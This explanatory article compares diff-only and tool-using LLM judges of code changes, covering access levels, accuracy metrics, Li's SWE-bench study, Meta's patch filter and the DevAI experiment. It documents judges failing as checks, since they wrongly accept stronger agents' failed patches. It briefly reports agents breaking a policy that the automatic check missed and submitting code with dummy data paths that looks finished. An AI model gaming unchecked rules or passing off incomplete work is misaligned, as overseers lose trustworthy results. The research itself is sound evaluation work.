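# Judging code changes with LLMs: reading the diff versus exploring the repository and running the code

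## What separates a judge that reads a diff from one that uses tools?

Programmers keep a program's source code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change made to them. To fix a bug or add a feature, they usually edit a few lines, and a standard tool then produces a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. A patch is the same change in a form that another program can apply to the repository, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In most shared projects, the author of a patch then opens a pull request, which submits the patch and a description of its purpose for review before a maintainer merges it into the main version of the code.

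The login code in Django, a framework for building websites in Python, used to query the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The fix, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints, adds two lines to one file so that the code stops if the username or password is missing. The diff contains those two lines, each marked with a plus sign, and a few unchanged lines around them to show where they go.

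Most projects check whether such a repair is right partly with a test suite, a collection of short programs that each run a piece of the software and compare the result with what it should be. People check the rest by reading the code. Both take a lot of work. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialist knowledge it takes. Somebody also has to write the automated tests and set up the environment in which they run.

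An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a piece of work and some criteria and returns a verdict. He and colleagues define the inputs as the type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two or ranking several), the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference such as a known correct solution. The output is a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. He and colleagues found 42 studies of such judges in software engineering up to August 2025, but the judges evaluated code patches in only five of them.

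### A mapping and a loop

That definition leaves open how the model arrives at its verdict. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, separate two ways. In the simpler one the judge is a fixed mapping:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being judged, C is any context supplied with it (the issue, a scoring guide, a reference solution) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can base its verdict only on x, C and what the model learned in training. If the decisive fact is in a file that nobody included in C, the judge has to guess.

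The other way is a loop. At step t the judge has a state s_t, which holds the case and everything found so far. A policy π picks an action a_t. The environment returns an observation o_t, and an update rule u folds it into the next state:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t),  o_t = Ω(a_t),  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

After T steps, a function g turns the final state into the verdict, ŷ = g(s_T). In the Django case, the first action might be a search for every call to the login method. The observation is the list of calls, and the next action opens one of the files containing them. The number of steps can be fixed beforehand, or the judge can stop when the evidence looks sufficient.

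You et al. count a check as part of the loop if it obtains evidence, tests a particular claim or reassesses an earlier judgment in light of another finding, and if its result feeds into the verdict. Asking five copies of a model for an overall score and taking the majority does not qualify, and neither does a long chain of reasoning in a single pass. A pipeline that always runs the test suite first and hands the log to the model does qualify, even though the model does not choose which checks to run. So do two judges that criticise each other's reasoning without opening any files.

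For code changes, that boundary is too broad to be very useful, because it puts a debate between two models in the same category as a full run of the tests. Two narrower terms work better. A static judge gives its verdict in one pass over material supplied to it, with no tools. (This is unrelated to static analysis, which means inspecting code with software without running it.) An agentic judge chooses checks, carries them out with tools, and uses the results in its verdict. The pipeline with the test log falls between the two.

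A second distinction is independent of this one. A verdict is execution-grounded if it rests on the observed behaviour of running code, and execution-free if the judge reached it without running the repository's code, however many files it opened. An agentic judge picks its own checks, which may or may not include running code.

### Five levels of access

Published judges differ a great deal in what they may look at and do. Five levels cover most of the range.

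1. Diff only: the judge receives the diff, usually with the issue or the pull request's description.
2. Diff plus supplied files: a person or a fixed program adds further material, and the judge cannot ask for more.
3. Free reading and search: the judge has the repository and decides for itself what to open.
4. Running existing tests: the judge can also run the project's code and its test suite.
5. Writing and running new tests: the judge can also write checks of its own for the change at hand.

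Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied judges at level 1. Each received the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and returned "resolved" or "not resolved" with a probability. With the review prompt in *AACR-Bench* (2026), the model similarly receives the pull request's information and the diff, but it writes comments on defects.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, ran one task at the first three levels, which makes their set-up a convenient illustration. At level 1 the model received the problem statement and the patches. At level 2 it also received the full contents of every file that the patches modify. For the Django repair that would mean the whole of the login file, and still none of the files that call it. At level 3 the model could explore the repository with shell commands for up to 100 steps. (At every level it had the reference patch too,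 the known correct change that the maintainers merged. Its question was therefore whether a new patch behaves like a good one, which is a different question from whether an unfamiliar patch is right.)

Ugare and Chandra's level-3 judge could not run the project. They did not install its dependencies, provided no sandbox (an isolated environment for running code safely), and disabled the commands for viewing the project's history. The judge could run small Python scripts of its own to check how the language behaves in general, but it could not run any code from the repository.

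Many judges labeled "agentic" stop at this level. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a reviewer with five tools, which read a file, find a file, search the code, read the diff of another file in the same pull request, and record a comment. None of them runs anything. The judge in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the work behind the DevAI experiment, has modules that map a project's structure, locate and read files, and pull passages out of long logs, but none that runs the project. According to *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), such tools recover evidence from other files that a pre-selected context would leave out. This is a real gain over levels 1 and 2, but it only expands what the judge can read.

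A judge with access to the whole repository may also be limited in what it can report. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), the review agents could use the whole repository from before and after the change, but were instructed to report only problems that the pull request introduces or exposes. They could not add a missing test file, because only a separate agent that made the fixes had editing tools. In *OpenCodeReview*, the agent may similarly consult other files but comment only on the one assigned to it.

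Levels 4 and 5 need a sandbox containing a working copy of the software and its dependencies. You et al. categorized 34 tool-using judges from many fields and found that the two most common uses of tools were running code and searching. At level 4, running Django's existing test suite would show only that the two new lines broke nothing the suite checks. If no existing test covers a login without a username, the judge can show that the fault is gone only by moving to level 5 and writing a new test that attempts such a login and counts the database queries.

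### What counts as a right verdict

Researchers measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with three standards, each of which has gaps.

Test outcomes are the most common evidence of whether a code change is correct. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects, supplies two sets of tests with each problem, and a patch must pass both. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that passing the first set means the edit solves the issue, and passing the second means it has not inadvertently broken unrelated code.

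Tests can be too weak to catch a wrong patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) calls a patch that passes its tests "plausible" because it may still be wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) names two causes: tests that never exercise the code the patch affects, and tests that exercise it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct. Tests can also be too strict, which casts doubt on the claim in *SWE-ABS* that a correct patch must pass them. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened version of the benchmark, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a sound solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests cover all three issues that the original pull request fixed, but the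 description covers only one. The auditors picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the share does not carry over to the whole set, but even if every other problem were flawless, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. Li uses test outcomes from the same benchmark but calls them a reference standard rather than ground truth, which seems right.

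Experts can judge things that no test measures, such as whether a program meets a loosely worded requirement. But their labels are slow to collect, and experts disagree. Zhuge and colleagues employed three evaluators, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of items before the group debated and reached a consensus. A judge that disagrees with one expert may therefore be agreeing with another. The researchers also acknowledge that the consensus itself probably contains some errors.

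The remaining measure is what human reviewers said or decided about a pull request. It is the closest to what a software team wants to know, but it is noisy. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each one, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR divided acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this noise, and concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the benchmark's tests do not check. The conditions were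 somewhat artificial, since the reviewers could not run the projects' usual automated checks and the coding agents had no chance to revise their work.

Scoring a judge against reviewers' written comments also means that a real problem it finds counts as a false alarm if the reviewer didn't mention it. The reviewer may have thought the line was fine, or may never have looked at it.

A judge's accuracy therefore depends on whether it is measured against tests or maintainers' judgment. Rejecting a patch that works but is badly written is an error if the tests are the standard, though maintainers might also have rejected it.

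### The measures, and a judge that rejects everything

The simplest measure is the alignment rate, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human consensus. When verdicts are compared with test results instead, researchers usually call this accuracy. The measure is misleading when one kind of item is much more common than the other. For example, if 85 of 100 patches are bad, a judge that rejects every patch without reading it is right 85% of the time.

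Measuring acceptance rates separately for good and bad patches exposes a judge that rejects everything. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad patches that the judge accepts. Youden's J is the acceptance rate on good patches minus the acceptance rate on bad ones. A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to patch quality has J = 0. The judge that rejects everything accepts 0% of both good and bad patches, so its J is also 0.

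A selective judge that accepts 12 of the 15 good patches and 17 of the 85 bad ones judges 12 + 68 = 80 patches correctly, fewer than the judge that read nothing. Its J is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The last column of the table shows the same selective judge on a set with equal numbers of good and bad patches.

| | Rejects everything, 15 good and 85 bad | Selective judge, 15 good and 85 bad | Selective judge, 50 good and 50 bad |
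|---|---|---|---|
| Good patches accepted | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| Bad patches accepted | 0 | 17 | 10 |
| Agreement with the truth | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | undefined | 41% | 80% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Precision in the table is the share of accepted patches that are good, and recall is the share of good patches that the judge accepts. Between the last two columns, precision nearly doubles and Cohen's kappa also changes, although the judge is the same. Kappa corrects the observed agreement p_o for p_e, the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept its own overall acceptance rate: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). In the middle column, the judge accepts 29% of the patches and 15% are good, so p_e = 0.29 × 0.15 + 0.71 × 0.85 = 0.647, and κ = 0.153 / 0.353 = 0.43.

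Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J for these reasons, or for balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2 and ranks judges identically. They describe two judges that looked for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of the items were violations. One caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless items; the other caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Their other objection to kappa is that it measures consistency between two raters, which is irrelevant when the right answer is known.

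If two coding agents truly differ by 10 percentage points in their share of good patches, a judge with J = 0.60 will on average report a difference of 6 points, provided it errs at the same rates on both agents' work. Li tested that assumption for three diff-only judges on patches from 35 coding-agent submissions, and it failed for all three. J also weights the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection equally, but a team that merges code without further review may consider wrong acceptances worse, so the false acceptance rate is worth reporting alongside J.

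For reviewers that write comments instead of giving verdicts, precision is the share of their findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real problems that they find. Kappa and J can seldom be calculated for these reviewers because both require a count of true negatives, and there is no way to count the problems that a piece of code doesn't have.

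## What does a judge miss when it sees only the diff?

A diff shows only the edits and a few unchanged lines around each one, but whether an edit is right often depends on code elsewhere in the repository. Suppose a function returns an empty list when a search finds nothing, and a patch makes it return None, Python's null value, instead. Any caller that loops over that result will now crash, but a judge that sees only the diff could miss this because the callers may all be in files the patch doesn't change. Similarly, the two lines added in the Django repair don't show whether another part of the framework relies on calling the login code without a username.

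A judge that sees only the diff can also mistake which function a changed line calls. In a Django case that Ugare and Chandra studied, a changed line appeared to call one of Python's built-in functions, but the file defined its own function with the same name. If such a definition is outside the diff, the judge will probably assume that the line calls the built-in.

Other gaps concern quality more than correctness. A diff cannot show that a new helper function duplicates an old one, because the old one has not changed. It rarely shows the project's conventions either. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that coding agents tend to write redundant code instead of reusing what exists, yet reviewers express fewer negative emotions towards agents' pull requests than towards people's. It suggests that reviewers check whether the code works but not whether it repeats existing logic, though this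 is a conjecture. If it is right, reviewers underreport duplication, and a judge scored against their comments gains little by looking for it.

### How often the missing code matters

The engineers who checked the 1,505 review comments in *AACR-Bench* recorded how much code a reviewer would need to see to write each one. A single hunk (one continuous block of the diff) was enough for 754 comments (50%). Another 518 (34%) needed the whole file, and 233 (15%) needed other files or the pull request's description. A judge with the full diff and the description could therefore write somewhat more than half of the comments. But language models generated 1,114 of them, so if models overlook problems whose evidence is far from the change, the benchmark will underrepresent those problems.

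*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, the models detected only 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Adding extracts from the surrounding code lowered all eight scores. This is weak evidence against supplying more context, because the prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long and the median pull request added 158 lines across six files, which left little room for surrounding code. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 34% and 66%, for the share of pull requests whose issues are visible in the changed lines.

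Farrag (2026) made a much larger count in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measuring how often reviewers name existing code that a pull request does not touch. In one example, the reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to a function in a file outside the change. Farrag's program picks out names that a reviewer has written as code, file paths or links, and looks them up in the repository as it stood before the pull request. A comment counts if at least one name matches something outside the changed files.

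Of 92,042 comments on coding agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% did so. Some matches will be coincidences, so Farrag also looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched.

The share rises with repository size. For each tenfold increase in code files, the odds that a comment on an agent's pull request names outside code rise by a factor of 1.35 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). Farrag's model predicts a share of 3.1% for a repository at the tenth percentile of size and 6.7% at the ninetieth. Most of the rise seems to come between small repositories, with fewer than about 300 code files, and mid-sized ones, with up to about 3,000. Beyond that, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the share keeps rising.

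Pull requests without signs of agent authorship show much the same pattern. In the 1,845 repositories that had both kinds, reviewers named outside code in 6.5% of comments on agents' pull requests and 4.3% of comments on people's. Most of that gap may be a measurement error, because the program found an estimated 59% of the true references in comments on agents' pull requests but only 39% in comments on people's. Correcting for missed references and false matches gives roughly 9% for both groups. However, the correction rests on just 21 missed references in a sample of 600 comments, which language models labelled and people only partly checked. Farrag also found no robust difference in how steeply the two shares rise with repository size. How often reviewers need to refer to outside code seems to depend more on the repository than on whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

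Even 9% is a poor estimate of how often a judge needs to look beyond the diff. It misses bugs that a reviewer finds by reading the callers but describes without naming those callers, and bugs that go unmentioned because the reviewer never looks at the callers. It also counts many comments that would not alter a verdict based on tests, since code that ignores an existing helper can still pass every test. Some of the comments do point to an incomplete change. By the end of the pull request, its author had also changed 10.9% of the outside files that reviewers named, compared with 0.9% of randomly chosen files from the same directories. Farrag cannot say whether the comments prompted those changes.

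### False acceptance rises with the agent's ability

Li measured how often a diff-only judge reaches the wrong verdict, which none of these counts shows. The study used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, across 250 of its issues. All 35 used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness (the software that gives a model its tools and working loop), with different models, settings and versions. The benchmark's tests had already graded the patches, and the agents' success rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. Three judges each assessed 8,743 patches, seeing only the issue and the patch. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li reports its results separately.

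| Judge | Bad patches accepted (median across agents) | Lowest and highest for any agent | Good patches rejected (median) | Correlation of false acceptance with agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% | 22.2% | 0.87 |

The judges accepted most good patches but also many bad ones. The share of bad patches they accepted depended heavily on which agent had written them. Raw rates could mislead, because agents fail on different issues and some issues may be harder to judge. The correlations in the last column therefore compare each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. Compared this way, failed patches from the more successful half of the agents were accepted 21 to 26 percentage points more often than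 those from the less successful half. The judges also accepted good patches from stronger agents more often, but the increase was smaller, so Youden's J was lower for stronger agents.

After seeing these results, Li ran a follow-up on eight submissions that used a different harness, OpenHands, with the same judges, prompt and 250 issues. An agent's success rate had an average correlation of 0.94 with false acceptance and −0.94 with J. The judges accepted failures from the four strongest configurations 18 to 28 points more often than failures from the four weakest. The pattern is therefore not limited to one harness, but the follow-up did not test it on other issues. The eight configurations also differed in model, date and computing budget, so the study cannot separate the effect of ability from the effects of those differences.

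Li's results support neither of two possible explanations. The first is that strong agents fail by a narrow margin. Li tested a related prediction, that judges would accept more failed patches on issues that most other agents had solved, and found the reverse. False acceptance was 38 to 48 points lower on issues that all the other agents had solved than on issues that none had. The second explanation is that agents' closing messages persuade judges. The main experiment hid these messages, so Li revealed them for some verdicts in a randomised test. False acceptance changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

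The cause is therefore unknown. Weak agents may make mistakes that are visible in the changed lines, while strong agents' mistakes may lie mostly in how the patch interacts with the rest of the code. That would fit the results, but Li did not examine where the faults were.

### How a judge can report a gain that does not exist

If a judge's false acceptance rate depends on the agent, the judge can misreport whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Let p be the share of a version's patches that are truly good, a the judge's acceptance rate on good patches and f its false acceptance rate. The judge then reports a success rate of

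q = p·a + (1 − p)·f

Let the subscripts o and n stand for the old and new versions, D = p_n − p_o for the true gain, and J_o = a_o − f_o for Youden's J on the old version. Li writes the error in the comparison, the reported gain minus the true gain, as

e = δ − (1 − J_o)·D,  where δ = (a_n − a_o)·p_n + (f_n − f_o)·(1 − p_n)

The term (1 − J_o)·D is the shrinkage that an imperfect judge causes even when its error rates are constant. The term δ comes from the change in the judge's error rates between versions, and it can be large even when D is zero.

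Suppose both versions of the agent truly solve 60% of issues, and the judge accepts 90% of the good patches from each. It accepts 20% of the old version's bad patches but 30% of the new version's. The old version's reported success rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 62%, and the new version's is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 66%. The reported rate rises by 4 points even though the two versions are equally good. The formula gives the same answer, since D = 0 and δ = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04.

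The table adds three variations, all with the same old version.

| New version's true success rate | Bad patches accepted from new version | True gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0 | +4 points |
| 70% | 20% | +10 points | +7 points |
| 70% | 30% | +10 points | +10 points |
| 56% | 30% | −4 points | +1.6 points |

In the third row, the two kinds of error cancel exactly, so the judge gets the right answer by luck. In the last row, the judge reports the worse agent as better.

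One remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on the old version, which has test results, and use them to correct the new version's score: p_n ≈ (q_n − f_o) / J_o. This removes the shrinkage but leaves an error of δ / J_o. In the example with equally good agents, the false gain grows from 4 points to 0.04 / 0.70 = 5.7 points. On the real patches, J was much lower, with medians of 0.19 to 0.38 depending on the judge. There the correction increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons, and the average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of that increase is sampling noise, which dividing by J also magnifies, but the increase was much smaller in Li's simulations of judges with constant error rates.

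The 60 comparisons come from 20 pairs of successive versions, each assessed by three judges. The tests showed an improvement in nine pairs and were inconclusive in the other eleven. In eight of the 33 comparisons from those eleven pairs, the judge's 95% interval still indicated an upgrade. For example, one update combined a newer version of the harness with a higher effort setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests measured a change of −0.4 points in the share of issues solved (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but GPT-5 mini estimated +8.0 and GPT-6 Sol estimated +9.6, with both intervals entirely above zero.

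Some of the upgrades in these eight cases may have been real improvements. In six of them the tests also leaned towards the new version, but there wasn't enough data to settle it. The judges also missed three improvements that the tests had established. In total they disagreed with the tests in 11 of 60 cases, or about 18%, compared with roughly 33% for Li's simulated judges with constant error rates. One possible reason, illustrated in the third row of the table, is that the two errors partly cancel when a better agent's failures are also more convincing. The judges ranked all 35 agents reasonably well, but they were least reliable for the close comparisons between successive versions that developers care about most.

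Li recommends using the judge to choose which comparisons to examine more closely, then running the tests for both versions on a random sample of issues. Combining the judge's verdicts with the test results at that stage helps only a little, narrowing the interval by about 5% with 80 issues.

### What the test labels leave open

Some patches that the judges accepted but the tests rejected may have been correct, since the benchmark's tests can reject sound solutions. Li gave a sample of patches to another model, GPT-5.5, along with the reference patches and the maintainers' test changes but not the test results. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted (23%) and 86 of 175 passing patches that most had rejected (49%). These rates are high, but Li deliberately sampled cases where judges and tests disagreed.

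The label errors would explain the main finding only if they were concentrated among the stronger agents' failures. Li found no sign of this. The share of disputed failures was unrelated to an agent's success rate, and adjusting for the disputes lowered average false acceptance by only 2 to 4 points. But GPT-5.5 may miss the same problems as the judges. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, who have not yet labelled any.

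A judge can also appear wrong when it applies a different standard from the reference, and not only with code. In a separate experiment with customer-service agents, GPT-6 Sol rated the weaker of two agents 17.8 points higher than the stronger one on retail tasks, although the benchmark's automatic check scored it 9.0 points lower. The stronger agent habitually sent messages and used tools in the same turn. The written policy forbids this, but the check covers only the final state of the database.

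Li did not test an agentic judge, which could search the repository or run the code. Such a judge might accept fewer of the strong agents' failures, or it might accept them too. Li also notes that the judges may have been trained on these public issues and their solutions. If so, their training gave them some information about the code outside the diff, and a diff-only judge may do worse on a company's private code.

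### A diff-only filter at Meta

A company that wants to screen out one agent's bad patches has less need for a judge that treats different agents alike, and may tolerate one that misses many of them. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter at Meta, where an agent repairs code after a test fails. A patch can pass that test and still be unwelcome, for instance because it relies on an outdated library. Once the test passes, a small language model receives the patch, with instructions and ten examples each of acceptable and unacceptable patches, and predicts whether an engineer would accept it. The system discards the patches the model rejects and sends the rest through the company's automated builds and tests, then to a human reviewer.

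To check the filter, engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches, judging 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The model rejected 72 of the 187 bad patches and 11 of the 57 good ones, so 87% of its rejections were right. (The paper's table of precision and recall has the two classes the wrong way round, but the counts in its text are clear.)

The 87% is only ten points better than rejecting patches at random, which would have been right 77% of the time because 77% of the patches were bad. The model accepted 80.7% of the good patches and 61.5% of the bad ones (115 patches), and the difference between these rates gives J = 0.19. It agreed with the engineers on only 48% of the patches. Of the patches it accepted, 29% were good, compared with 23% before filtering.

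The filter may still have been worth using. It would have kept 72 bad patches from reaching engineers while discarding 11 good ones, and Maddila and colleagues worried more about wasting reviewers' time and losing their trust than about discarding a usable fix. From February to April 2025, engineers merged 405 of the 1,589 patches the system sent them (25.5%). The researchers attribute this partly to the filter, but they did not report results without it.

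Engineers' comments on the agent's work show what such a filter cannot catch. One engineer wrote that a patch would have removed a setting that a program in production was still using. In a sample of 100 comments, 11 were about this kind of unfamiliarity with the production environment. Searching the repository might have found that setting, but other facts, such as which features the company is rolling out, may not be in the code.

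## What did the DevAI experiment show about agreement with human judges?

Li's study leaves open whether a judge with tools would have accepted fewer bad patches. Zhuge and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge in 2024, in the experiment that introduced the "agent-as-a-judge", but they used small new programs instead of patches. A judge that could look through a program's files agreed with a panel of human experts on about 90% of points, and a static judge agreed on about 70%. However, the judge with file access ran no code, and many of the points concerned little more than whether the right file existed and looked plausible.

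### The tasks and the human verdicts

Zhuge and colleagues created DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks. Each has a written request and a list of requirements (365 across all tasks), which often name the file where the result should be. One task asks for a system that forecasts shop sales. The program must load a particular dataset, split it into training and test data, train a given type of neural network and save it, plot the forecasts, plot them against the real sales, and put both plots on a web page with interactive controls. Most of these requirements depend on earlier ones, since the program can't plot forecasts without a trained model. The researchers could therefore count every requirement a program met, or only those whose prerequisites it had also met.

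Three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted all 55 tasks. Each ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and had 30 minutes per task. They produced very little code, averaging 11 lines per task for MetaGPT, 97 for OpenHands and 273 for GPT-Pilot. MetaGPT saved an average of 0.42 code files per task, so it must often have saved none.

Three of the paper's authors then judged each requirement as met or not met. They worked separately for 58 hours in total, then debated their disagreements for 9.5 hours until they agreed on every requirement. They concluded that GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements, OpenHands 42.9% and MetaGPT 22.1%. These shares fall to 29.0%, 28.7% and 6.6% if a requirement counts as met only when its prerequisites were also met. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one task in full, and MetaGPT completed none.

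### The judge's modules

The judge, which also ran on GPT-4o, had eight modules in its first design. The final version checks each requirement in roughly the following steps. The "graph" module maps the project's files and their dependencies. "Locate" picks up to five files that the requirement refers to, and "read" opens them, including images and other formats. If the judge also has the trajectory (the record of the coding agent's steps and their results), "retrieve" extracts the relevant steps. "Ask" then gives the model the requirement and the collected evidence, and the model outputs "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short reason.

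The researchers dropped the other three modules: "search", which looks for relevant code snippets; "planning", which decides what to do next; and "memory", which recalls earlier verdicts. They had added the modules one at a time while judging OpenHands's work, and removed any that clearly lowered the alignment rate.

| Module added | Alignment with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Ask | 65.0% |
| Graph | 76.0% |
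| Read | 82.2% |
| Locate | 90.4% |
| Search (then removed) | 86.1% |
| Retrieve | 90.2% |
| Planning | 88.5% |
| Memory | 88.0% |

Search lowered alignment by more than four points, and two other search methods did not recover the loss. Zhuge and colleagues suggest that the projects were too small to need searching, because all the code in a project would usually fit into a single prompt. If so, the gain from "locate" must come mainly from removing distracting text, and a static judge might get the same benefit if someone chose its context well. On a large repository that doesn't fit into a prompt, "locate" would also have to find the relevant files, which DevAI hardly tests.

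The researchers think that memory made the judge worse because one wrong verdict influenced the next, and that planning made evidence collection less consistent. Without planning, the judge follows a mostly fixed sequence, and its main choice is which files to open. It is still an agentic judge in the sense used here, but much closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent that follows up on whatever it finds.

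The ablation's 90.4% alignment is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the modules by their alignment on OpenHands's projects and then reported the alignment on those same projects. They also compared ways of shortening the trajectories on GPT-Pilot's projects. Cutting the end of a trajectory reduced alignment from 86.6% to 82.5%, presumably because the last steps record the project's final state. Cutting the beginning did not reduce alignment.

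### Agreement for each coding agent

The table gives the alignment rates for all three coding agents, with Cohen's kappa in brackets where we could calculate it from the published figures. We also calculated the last row.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, without trajectories | 84.2% (0.52) | 65.3% (0.25) | 60.4% (0.11) |
| Agentic, without trajectories | 88.5% (0.68) | 83.9% (0.68) | 90.4% (0.80) |
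| Static, with trajectories | 68.9% (0.18) | 71.9% (0.42) | 70.8% (0.40) |
| Agentic, with trajectories | 92.1% (0.77) | 86.6% (0.73) | 90.2% (0.80) |
| Single human evaluator, average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Single human evaluator, best | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Majority vote of the three | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Always answering "not met" | 77.9% (0) | 55.2% (0) | 57.1% (0) |

(The text of the paper gives 92.07% for the agentic judge on OpenHands with trajectories, but in the paper's own table that figure belongs to MetaGPT. A later version of the paper lists 36 errors by category, which fits the table's 90.16% for OpenHands.)

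The agentic judge agreed with the human consensus more often than the static judge in all six comparisons. The gap was only four points on MetaGPT without trajectories, but most of MetaGPT's requirements were unmet, so a judge could often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. On OpenHands without trajectories, the humans counted 42.9% of the requirements as met and the static judge only 11.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.429 × 0.115 + 0.571 × 0.885 = 0.555. The observed agreement was 0.604, which gives κ = (0.604 − 0.555) / (1 − 0.555) = 0.11, barely better than chance. The agentic judge's kappa in the same setting was 0.80.

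We can also use the same figures to work out which mistakes the judges made. If the humans count a share a of the requirements as met, the judge counts a share b, and they agree on a share p_o, then the share that both count as met is (p_o + a + b − 1) / 2. We also calculated the acceptance rates without trajectories from this formula.

| Coding agent | Met requirements accepted, static | Met requirements accepted, agentic | Unmet requirements accepted, static | Unmet requirements accepted, agentic |
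|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 58% | 81% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 25% | 91% | 2% | 22% |
| OpenHands | 17% | 89% | 7% | 8% |

The static judge mainly erred by rejecting good work. It recognised only 17% of the requirements that OpenHands had met, while the agentic judge recognised 89%. The agentic judge's whole advantage came from recognising more of the met requirements, since its false acceptance rate was no lower than the static judge's for any of the three agents and was much higher for GPT-Pilot. Li's diff-only judges had the opposite fault and accepted too many bad patches. A judge given a patch always has something plausible to read. In DevAI the decisive evidence was often a particular file, and a judge that didn't find it may have treated the work as missing.

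GPT-Pilot's high false acceptance rate may have a similar explanation. It wrote the most code, and one of the evaluators said it often used dummy data paths. Code like that can look finished to a reader who doesn't run it. The agentic judge marked three of GPT-Pilot's tasks as fully completed, while the humans marked only one.

The static judge also ranked the agents incorrectly. Without trajectories, it judged that MetaGPT had met the most requirements (19.4%) and OpenHands the fewest (11.5%), although the humans found that MetaGPT had met about half as many as either of the others. The agentic judge ranked the three in the same order as the humans, but it put GPT-Pilot 10 points ahead of OpenHands, while the humans put it 2 points ahead.

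The static judge behaved differently when given trajectories, but it was still unreliable. On OpenHands it now accepted 66% of the met requirements but also 26% of the unmet ones. On MetaGPT its alignment fell to 68.9%, nine points below a judge that always answers "not met". Trajectories are long and include the coding agent's comments on its own progress, and either could mislead a judge that receives everything at once. The agentic judge extracted only the relevant steps, and its alignment rose by 3.6 points on MetaGPT and 2.7 on GPT-Pilot, and fell by 0.3 on OpenHands. With trajectories, its false acceptance rate was 6% to 14%, compared with 20% to 26% for the static judge. But the researchers had to write custom code to collect the trajectories, which they consider almost unobtainable in practice.

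### Is the judge as good as a person?

The table only partly supports Zhuge and colleagues' conclusion that the agentic judge could be more useful than an average lone evaluator. With trajectories, which the human evaluators also had, the judge beat the average evaluator on all three agents. Without them, it scored about one point lower than the average evaluator on MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot. It beat the best evaluator only on OpenHands, by one or two requirements out of 365, and was always well below the majority vote.

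The individual evaluators behind that average also differed widely. One agreed with the consensus on only 76% to 83% of requirements, depending on the agent, while the other two agreed on 87% to 93%. Averaged over the three coding agents, the judge with trajectories agreed with the consensus on 89.6% of requirements, about the same as the second-best evaluator (89.5%) and below the best (91.2%).

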